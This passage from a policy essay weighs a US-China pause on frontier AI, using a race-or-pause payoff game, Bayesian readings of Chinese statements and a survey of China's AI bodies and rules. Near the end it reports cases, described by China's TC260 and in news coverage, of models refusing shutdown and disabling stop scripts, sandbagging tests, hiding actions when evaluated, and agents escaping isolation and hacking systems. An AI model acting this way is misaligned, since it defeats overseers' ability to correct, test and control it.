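Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies that such a coalition leaves out a country on which its own safety depends. An engineered virus or a runaway AI would also harm the coalition's members. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, including China, and states are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan's model is the nuclear age, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors covered rivals as well as friends.

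Anthropic answers that talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. That is plausible as a general point about bargaining, but the paper gives no example of it working, and nuclear history is some evidence against it. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The treaties that Ryan admires came after the Soviet Union had caught up. One precedent cannot settle the matter, and a coalition could still be a useful first step if its members let China join later on terms that Beijing might accept.

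Ryan himself raises a different objection, that checking may be too hard. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. He takes this as a reason to start designing checks early. It is at least as much a reason to doubt that the United States would accept the inspections it wants China to accept.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

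Some critics think the argument helps bring about the danger it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that so far only Washington seems to be promoting a race to superintelligence. The paper argues that if Washington goads Beijing into racing, the United States could lose, it could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or AI itself could win. Amodei once had a similar worry. According to The Cairo Review, he warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

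An American lead could itself provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it arrived suddenly and could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear power that saw this coming would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories, perhaps by hacking, before the project was finished. Bauschard says that an overwhelming American lead, which Americans regard as a margin of safety, could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to human-level general AI.

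This criticism does not fully apply to Anthropic's paper, which expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. But a continuing contest also weakens the case against a short pause, because if no single moment decides the outcome, losing several months is a limited setback. The argument that a pause cedes ground is strongest in an intermediate case, where a one-year lead gives one side a large advantage in an area such as hacking and the other side cannot quickly recover.

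Harsh language may also make agreement harder. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. Its writer, a freelance policy adviser, concedes that the study did not cover political leaders. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a hostile official reaction to the September essay. But in that essay Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making machines, and Beijing would probably have objected to that however politely he had put it.

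The best reply is that China was competing long before anyone in Washington talked about superintelligence. Anthropic notes that China's main state programmes to build a chip industry began years before the American export controls. According to Chhabra, Xi Jinping told party leaders in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in AI and seize the initiative. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used that announcement to argue that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

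All of this shows that China wants to lead in technology, but not that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. American rhetoric did not create China's ambition, but it could still influence the form it takes.

### A two-player example

A simple game shows which of these disagreements matter most. Two countries each choose to race or pause without knowing the other's choice. A decisive lead is worth 10 to a country, parity 5, and falling behind 0. A catastrophe is worth −40 to both, whoever causes it. Its probability is *p* if both race, *q* if only one races, and zero if both pause.

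If both countries pause, each gets 5. A country that races alone gets 10 if all goes well and −40 if it does not, so it averages 10(1 − q) − 40q, or 10 − 50q. The country that paused averages −40q. If both race, each averages 5(1 − p) − 40p, or 5 − 45p.

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | −40q |
| Race | 10 − 50q | 5 − 45p |

Suppose both countries have agreed to pause and one considers cheating. It gains only if 10 − 50q is more than 5, which means q is below 10%. Above 10%, a country that expects the other to pause does better by pausing too, so a joint pause holds without penalties. Each side still needs to know that the other has really stopped.

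Now suppose the other country is certain to race. Pausing alone is better than racing when −40q is greater than 5 − 45p. If p is 30%, q must be below about 21% for the pause to cut the risk enough to make up for falling behind.

The results for four pairs of beliefs are as follows.

| p | q | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 5 | 7.5 | −1.75 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma: racing is always better for each |
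| 30% | 25% | 5 | −2.5 | −8.5 | −10 | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| 30% | 15% | 5 | 2.5 | −8.5 | −6 | Pausing is always better for each |
| 30% | 5% | 5 | 7.5 | −8.5 | −2 | Each prefers to do the opposite of the other |

With p at 30% and q at 25%, each country will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, and they believe it describes the real contest over superintelligence.

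In the last row, pausing alone is still better than joining a race, but the other country does not want to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar situation, which they call Subversion, in a richer model where one country starts ahead and neither is sure that superintelligence is possible. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The holdout argument predicts that China would act like that follower, but in this situation the leader is still right to pause.

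Their model also supports one of Anthropic's worries. A race that neither side can escape is most likely when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners then has the greatest chance of changing who wins. A smaller prize for the winner, or more doubt about whether anyone can win, makes a pause more feasible.

### When China's absence is decisive

In the example, a person who puts the risk of a two-sided race below about 11% should never want to pause alone, even if doing so removed the risk completely, so China's absence is decisive for them. Roussel and colleagues use 15% as the risk from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. At 15%, pausing alone is worthwhile only if it brings the risk down to about 4% or less, so China's absence is still decisive unless most of the danger comes from American laboratories. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*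 that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That figure covers only extinction, so his estimate for all catastrophes would presumably be higher.

At 30%, the answer depends on how much of the danger an American pause removes. Someone who thinks Chinese laboratories are reckless will expect it to remove little, and so will reject a pause without China, even one that includes America's allies. But the same belief implies that q is well above 10%, which makes a joint pause with China easier to sustain.

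For someone who fears Chinese domination, falling behind might be worth −20 instead of 0. Pausing alone can then make sense only if the risk of a two-sided race is above 55%. A joint pause still requires only that q exceed 10%, because neither side falls behind when both stop. Someone who fears Chinese power above all therefore has good reason to reject an allied pause and to demand strict checks, but no reason in this example to reject a joint pause that China keeps.

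The answer also depends on the length of the pause. The example assumes that a country which pauses alone ends up behind. If it restarts before the other catches up, and ends level, its payoff is 5 − 45q, which is better than racing whenever the pause reduces the risk. A pause that short can therefore make sense without China, but the pause of many years that Lifland thinks necessary does not, unless the risk from racing is very high.

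These numbers are illustrative, and a different value for catastrophe would change every threshold. If that value were −90 instead of −40, a joint pause would hold by itself once q passed 5%. Real governments can also watch each other and change course, so a country that detected cheating early would lose less than the example suggests.

The two governments may also hold different beliefs. Suppose that Washington puts p at 30% and q at 25%, while Beijing puts them at 15% and 5%. Washington would keep to a joint pause if it could count on China to do the same. But Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington, knowing this, would race too. Smith argues that advocates of safety need to make China "properly scared". In this example, that means convincing Beijing that q, the risk from a single racing country, is above 10%.

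## What the Chinese government has said about AI risk and about slowing down

Chinese leaders do not publish estimates of how likely a country racing to develop AI is to cause a catastrophe, so outsiders have to infer Beijing's view from its plans, speeches and diplomacy. English translations hide the fact that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes that in China the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control. Officials who ask for "safe and controllable" AI may mean a system that obeys its operators, a chatbot that does not embarrass the Communist Party, or both.

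### From the 2017 plan to the "stop button"

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for AI up to 2030, translated into English as DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The cabinet wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage" and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It set targets of 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the state news agency, puts the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, more than three times the target for that year, although officials may now count it more generously than they did in 2017.

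Only a small part of the plan deals with risk. The cabinet asked for an early-warning system for AI security and listed "robot alienation", which probably means robots escaping or turning against human purposes, among the problems that countries should study together. It was concerned about jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Chinese planners were therefore thinking about something like loss of control nine years ago, but they treated it as a subject for research and did not suggest that development should wait for the results.

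On 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council against AI becoming a "runaway wild horse" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He also said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", the phrase that advocates of a pause quote most readily. He was talking about testing AI systems throughout their life, so the phrase most naturally refers to switching off a system that misbehaves, not to pausing work on the next one.

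In the same speech, Zhang came closer to calling for a pause when he asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using "risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". No major Chinese text since then has gone as far. But he named no technology and left the companies to judge which ones qualified. He also accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building exclusive clubs to obstruct others, a complaint Beijing has repeated in almost everything it has said on the subject since.

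### The Global AI Governance Initiative, clause by clause

Three months later Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The Initiative is still the basis of China's position. In the week of the forum the United States tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China. Officials must have drafted the Initiative before the tightening, but the first controls had already been in place for a year.

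The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and 11 unnumbered proposals.

| Proposal | What China asks for | Bearing on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | AI that increases human wellbeing and helps with problems such as climate change | Little |
| 2. Sovereignty | Suppliers obey the laws of the countries they serve, and nobody uses AI to interfere in another state | No rule for or against foreign inspectors |
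| 3. Misuse and war | Joint action against terrorist and criminal use, and a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI | Restraint in general terms |
| 4. Equal rights | All countries may develop and use AI, share it on open-source terms and trade without technological barriers | Conflicts with freezing one country's lead |
| 5. Safety and human control | Testing by level of risk, and AI that always stays under human control | The best support for a pause, but with no test of control |
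| 6–8. Law, fairness and ethics | Privacy laws, no discrimination, and ethical review of research | Little |
| 9. Decisions | Consensus, gradual steps and respect for national differences | A slow route to any binding limit |
| 10. Tools | AI technology that helps to prevent AI risks | Could help with verification |
| 11. United Nations | More say for developing countries, and discussions about a UN institution to govern AI | A possible forum with no stated powers |

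The fifth proposal matters most to advocates of a pause. The ministry wants developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Taken literally, this would require a developer to stop if it could not show that it would keep control of its next model, and foreign negotiators could fairly press Beijing on that. However, the ministry does not define control, say who should judge it or attach any consequence to losing it.

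The sovereignty clause deals with AI products sold abroad and with interference in other countries' politics, so it does not rule out foreign inspectors, even though Chinese diplomats often use the principle of sovereignty to resist outside scrutiny. An objection to inspection could draw more easily on the ninth proposal, with its "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".

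The fourth proposal is the hardest to reconcile with a pause because it gives every country an equal right to develop AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". A pause at today's level would leave the United States ahead, and Beijing could quote its own Initiative to oppose it. A pause that set the same limit for both countries would treat them alike, but it would stop poorer countries from reaching the frontier, and China has presented itself as their spokesman. Open-source release is a separate problem, because no one can recall a model once its weights are public. The proposal also opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which is plainly aimed at American chip controls.

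The ministry supports *discussions* about establishing a United Nations institution that would "coordinate efforts" on major issues. Coordination could one day include inspecting data centres, but nothing in the text suggests that the ministry had this in mind.

The Initiative contains no limit on capability or compute, no condition under which anyone would stop, no inspection, no duty to report accidents, no penalty and no deadline. It does not mention superintelligence. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed two weeks later at Britain's AI safety summit, sets no limits either, and governments rarely put such provisions into a first declaration of principles. China has had three years to add what the Initiative lacked, so its later texts are a better guide to its position.

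### From Davos to Xi's speech on loss of control

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the party's top committee, answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos by comparing it to a car on a fast road. Without control of the brakes, he said, "we can't confidently press the accelerator" (Cao 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*).

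According to the official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), Ding warned that "disorderly competition" between countries would become a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He cited the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as useful experience, promised that China would not engage in "excessive international competition", and said that China was confident of managing AI well.

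Taken at face value, these remarks suggest that Ding saw a race among several countries as dangerous but thought China could keep its own AI safe. In the two-player example, that means a fairly high *p* and a low *q*, and a country that thinks *q* is low is tempted to cheat on a joint pause. But an answer given at a conference is weak evidence, because a vice-premier was unlikely to tell an audience of investors that his government might lose control of its AI.

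China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in July 2025. Only the tenth of its 13 points is mainly about safety. It calls for timely risk assessment, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and plans for emergencies. These measures are more practical than anything in the Initiative, and a joint pause would need most of them. The twelfth point adds platforms on which countries recognise each other's safety assessments, but as help for developing countries.

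Elsewhere in the plan, the ministry asks for more AI. It encourages "bold experimentation" in the second point, and in the fourth it asks countries to build computing power and data centres faster. A ministry preparing to limit compute would not have asked for faster construction. The plan is best read as a programme for developing AI quickly with safety rules attached, which is also what the State Council wanted in 2017.

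Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 was his first keynote in the event's nine years. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, said that AI must be "always under human control" and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Triolo calls the safety passage groundbreaking and reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that they could have written it. Xi spoke four days before OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, so he was not reacting to that incident.

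But in the sentence after his call for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Fortune (2026) links this to the American-led restrictions that have kept advanced technology from China. He also said that China wanted the "fine steed" of AI to gallop "with both speed and stability", a more optimistic image than Zhang's horse. His numerical pledges all concerned the spread of AI, with 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and he made no comparable pledge on safety.

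The two plans that officials released the same day strike a similar balance. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes one that covers better data, wider access to computing power and open-source development. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the other, on ethics, includes measures to prevent risk in proportion to its seriousness, but asks countries to act "in light of their national conditions".

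### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also used the conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of the 37 signatories is a major Western democracy.

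The founding agreement commits the organisation to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. According to the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, the organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source development. None of these functions involves inspection, though common standards could one day be useful to inspectors.

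WAICO could not host a joint pause in its present form, because the United States is not a member and China is the only member at the frontier of AI. WAICO also rests on the idea that every country should have a say, while a joint pause would begin as a deal between two. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the launch event that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI. China has still been willing to talk to Washington separately.

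Graylin sees WAICO mainly as a way to give developing countries infrastructure and skills. He agrees with those who call it a rival to the UN about Beijing's intentions, but thinks its actual programme is close to what the UN is proposing. He therefore recommends that Western governments send observers rather than boycott it.

### Beijing's reply to the calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his pacing essay on a Saturday, and China's foreign ministry responded the following Monday. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he urged everyone to promote open and inclusive development. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown that would bind every country.

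China's commerce ministry appears to have been harsher. Stan, citing the party newspaper Global Times, reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. But the ministry had used nearly the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay came out. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that it was then responding to American claims that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) describes the same statement and adds that the ministry threatened to retaliate. Either the ministry repeated itself or Global Times wrongly presented the earlier statement as a response to the essay.

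Caixin's *Business Brief (July 28)* (2026) reported that in July the ministry had already accused Washington of "AI hegemony" over proposed sanctions on Chinese companies. Officials make the same charge about distillation claims and chip controls, so it is poor evidence of what they think about pacing.

Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms policy, who said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead with restrictions on chips and models. It also quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen. Liu argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company turns into "strategic infrastructure". *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by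 Anxiety* (2026), published by the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, had made the commercial argument in June.

Xiang's objection is the strongest because it describes the essay accurately. But Xiang objects to unequal terms, and someone who held that objection could still accept equal ones. Chinese experts had also understood the offer of a mutual pause. A research centre at Fudan University had explained that Anthropic's earlier proposal depended on verification and on both countries taking part.

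Two weeks before the essay, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV had set out conditions for talks. The United States would first have to prove that its own AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and the two sides would have to agree on how to distinguish genuine security threats from competition. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that officials often use the account to signal policy. The demand for equal audits at least uses the language of verification, though the account asked only the United States to prove anything.

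State television soon changed its tone. Xi and Trump met in Washington on 24 September and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 5 October CCTV's programme *World Weekly* compared the threat from AI to that from nuclear weapons and asked whether people could still ensure that machines with near-human abilities behaved as intended. It quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that no country wants AI to take over. Three weeks before the broadcast, the foreign ministry had dismissed similar worries as fear-mongering.

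The programme's examples were all American, including an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government health database, so CCTV could present loss of control as a result of American carelessness. Even so, it told a Chinese audience that the danger was real, which makes it harder for officials to dismiss later.

### "Promising signals" or diplomacy?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, presents statements by Xi, Ding, Zhang and others as evidence of a desire to coordinate. It also quotes Premier Li Qiang, who asked in July 2025 for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". Some of the memo's strongest warnings come from Chinese scientists speaking for themselves, so they are weaker evidence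 of what the government would do.

The memo makes a good case that senior officials have talked about human control for years and that the subject has reached the top of the party. But its quotations tend to stop just before the conditions, so a negotiator who relied on it alone would be surprised when China raised them early in talks. MIRI quotes Xi on human control without his next sentence, about national security. It quotes Zhang on the stop button without the passage on hegemony, and the Initiative without the passage on the equal right to develop AI.

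Sceptics can read all this as diplomacy, aimed at winning over developing countries and discrediting export controls. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down, and described WAICO as part of a parallel, China-led system. Much of the record fits the sceptical reading. Xi launched the Initiative before an audience of Belt and Road countries, and his firm pledges are about supplying AI. The Chinese people Graylin met in Shanghai complained mostly about export controls and blacklists. He was also told that regulators still understand safety mainly as control of information, and he expects proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI to win little support. He thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects.

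This reading does not explain why Xi talked about loss of control, since developing countries are not asking for that. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held ten days before Xi spoke, governments mostly put building skills and capacity first, while non-government groups ranked safety first, according to Graylin. The passage also did not help the case against export controls, since people who worry about losing control of AI have one more reason to limit the supply of chips. Xi was more likely addressing Western governments, his own officials or both.

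A person can worry about AI and still distrust a competitor's plan to deal with it, as Xiao Qian does. MIRI quotes her as arguing in 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust to address the existential risks of AI, and in September 2026 Global Times quoted her against Amodei. The Chinese government probably holds both attitudes too.

### Telling a statement about governance from a willingness to stop

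A Chinese statement that showed willingness to stop might say that China will not train a model with more than a certain number of operations before a certain date, as long as the United States keeps to the same limit and each side can check the other's largest data centres. It would name something that China would otherwise build, accept the disadvantage of not building it, and let a rival check whether China kept its word. The public record contains no Chinese statement close to this.

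| Statement | On human control | What nobody should build | Checks by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, July 2023 | A "stop button" | Unspecified "risky technologies" | Evaluation throughout an AI's life, with no evaluator named |
| Initiative, October 2023 | AI always under human control | Nothing | Systems that people can review, with no reviewer named |
| Ding, January 2025 | Working brakes | Nothing | None |
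| Action Plan, July 2025 | Controllability as a general aim | Nothing | Mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| Xi, July 2026 | Measures against loss of control | Nothing | None |
| Guo, September 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | None |

Over three years, the Chinese government has become more direct about the dangers of AI, but its statements about stopping development have become no stronger and, if anything, have weakened since Zhang's appeal to companies.

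A government's statement is weak evidence that it would stop if a government with no intention of stopping would probably have made it too. Suppose an observer starts by putting the chance that Beijing would accept a fair joint pause at 20%. A willing government would very probably give a speech like Xi's, say with a 90% chance. An unwilling one might well do so too, say with a 70% chance, because talking about human control doesn't require it to give anything up. By Bayes' rule, the speech raises the observer's estimate only to about 24%.

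Hostile statements are also weak evidence. An unwilling government would almost certainly have attacked Amodei's essay (say a 95% chance), but a willing one would probably have attacked it too (say 80%), because the essay's terms were unequal. Guo's remark alone would lower the estimated chance that the government is willing from 20% to about 17%. The speech and the remark together leave it at about 21%. These percentages are invented, but sensible alternatives give much the same result, so neither MIRI's quotations nor the "fear-mongering" remark should change anyone's estimate much.

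Beijing's answer to an equal, checkable offer would be far more informative, but Washington has not made such an offer. A government willing to pause might have a 60% chance of publicly agreeing to detailed talks on one, and an unwilling government a 10% chance. On those assumptions, China's agreement would raise the same observer's estimate of the probability that it is willing from 20% to 60%.

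## What China's institutions, rules and scientists reveal

China's conduct at home is better evidence of its intentions than its diplomacy, because Beijing would sacrifice far more by slowing Chinese companies or giving regulators the power to enter their laboratories than it does by making speeches. So far China has used binding rules mainly to control what chatbots tell the public, and has addressed the risk of losing control of AI in voluntary guidance.

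### Who decides, and what they think AI is for

The Communist Party's leaders set the direction of AI policy, and the State Council turns it into plans. Below them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, writes many of the rules for AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests models. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, writes technical guidance under the CAC's direction.

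In China, people outside the state can advise on AI policy but have little power to resist it. The human rights researcher Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, contrasts this with the United States, where courts, companies and campaign groups pull policy in different directions. She expects Beijing to enter any negotiation with a more unified position than Washington's. If China's leaders decided to stop frontier training, Chinese companies would have little chance of fighting the decision in public.

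Local officials would still have reasons to dislike a pause. Graylin and colleagues report that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Cities compete for AI companies by offering free offices, computing power and access to city leaders. Central and local governments want shares in start-ups, and DeepSeek is already partly state-owned.

Outsiders know little about whether China's leaders expect superintelligence. Most of the evidence suggests that they see AI as an industry to build and a tool to spread through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council launched an "AI+" campaign to bring AI into every part of society, and CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025) describes the aim as a cycle in which innovation produces applications, which encourage more innovation. An official plan, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *AI Industry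 Standardization Guide*, gives the goal as "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry". Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one goal among several. Alibaba, which has a roadmap to superintelligence, is an exception.

In mid-2026 Chinese companies were still training separate models and publishing many of the best. If the Chinese government expected superintelligence to decide its contest with America, it would probably pool its best chips in one secret project instead. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same reports as Graylin, thinks Beijing's commitment to openness means it implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

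This may be changing. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) notes that all the Chinese laboratories began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic identified it as the route to self-improving AI. They may want it because coding tools sell, but a company that succeeds will have built much of what a race to superintelligence requires, whatever its government believes.

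Leaders who see AI as an industrial technology, and don't expect it to bring a decisive advantage, have less reason to cheat on a joint pause. They also have less reason to fear what they are building, and so less reason to want a pause. But a pause would set them back less than it first appears, because the AI+ campaign could continue with existing models.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

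China's nearest equivalent to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s. In 2023 some of China's leading AI figures attended Britain's Bletchley summit or signed an international statement on the risk of extinction, which made the subject more respectable in China. When other countries set up safety institutes, the group worked for a Chinese counterpart that could take part in international discussions without upsetting domestic priorities.

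The China AI Safety and Development Association was launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first and describes the body more accurately. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures are Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its phone number and address are Tsinghua's.

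Singer and colleagues found that the Association's main job was to represent China abroad. It showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing frontier models, and it has imposed no requirements on Chinese developers. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear. The researchers suspect that the government backed it mostly to gain a place in global discussions.

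They proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the Association's influence at home. The result was mixed. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, reported in its *World AI Conference Recap* that the Association hosted the conference's first plenary session on safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The government's action plan contained detailed safety proposals, but nobody explained how China would carry them out.

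Triolo, reporting on the 2026 conference, argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute because Beijing prefers to spread such work among overlapping bodies, as it does in semiconductors. He considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of frontier models. It runs OpenCompass, a testing system with hundreds of benchmarks, and trains large models itself, so its engineers know firsthand how such systems work.

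But the laboratory would be judging its competitors, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, and none that its results affect whether regulators approve a model. American testers also depend largely on cooperation, since President Trump's executive order made the 30-day review before release voluntary. But the American and British governments each have an official body responsible for testing frontier models, while China's safety network has several capable testers and none with clear responsibility.

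### Binding rules and voluntary frameworks

China regulates AI far more than the United States does. A contributor to ChinaFile counts dozens of binding and non-binding documents on generative AI. The main binding document, a set of interim measures that took effect in August 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability.

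The measures apply to services that companies offer to the public and exempt research kept in-house, so a Chinese company could train a far stronger model and use it internally without breaking them. This is a serious gap because loss of control can happen before a model is released, as when OpenAI agents escaped during a test in July 2026.

Newer rules follow the same pattern. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions that took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the agencies narrowed several provisions of their December 2025 draft but strengthened protections for children. Legislators also added a clause on AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new legal duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

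China has no general AI law, but three groups of legal scholars have drafted one. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft would require providers of AI agents to give users a way to stop the agents. It would also fine companies at least 12 months' wages for punishing an employee who reports a safety problem. Such drafts sometimes matter, and the personal information law that the legislature adopted in 2021 shares some content with a professor's 2019 draft. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports a proposal closer to a pause, from a senior legal scholar who wanted the central government to have the power to halt dangerous AI. The legislature has not adopted it.

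The authorities deal with loss of control most directly in the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every year since 2024. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calling the 2025 edition a "major leap" because it added a principle on preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) shows that TC260 also expressed growing concern in that edition about the abuse of open-source models.

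TC260 uses stronger language in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and asks people to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released the document on 14 September, the day the foreign ministry dismissed "fear-mongering" in its reply to Amodei. Two days earlier, Amodei had given almost the same reason for slowing down. The committee must have written its text before he published his, so Chinese specialists had probably reached the same worry on their own, or from the same incidents.

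TC260 also describes those incidents. Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the scripts meant to stop them. Others deliberately did worse on tests or hid what they had done once they recognised they were being evaluated. The committee also mentions models that broke out of isolation and hacked real systems to improve their scores, which matches the OpenAI incident.

The committee's recommendations are much milder. They make innovation and development the "first priority", and none of the five principles sets a level of capability at which a developer should stop. The committee calls for prompt action against risks to human survival and for research towards agreed guidelines on catastrophic risk, which do not yet exist. It also lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks of AI. If an American negotiator proposed talks on "AI safety", China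 could cite this standards document to put the controls on the agenda.

Officials admit that China's AI testing is incomplete. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, describes a planned system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In it, Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, said China still needed routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safeguards. If regulators can't yet test ordinary safeguards routinely, they are unlikely to have a reliable test for loss of control. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI expects to speed up work on national standards (*AI Safety in China #26*).

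### What the laboratories test and publish

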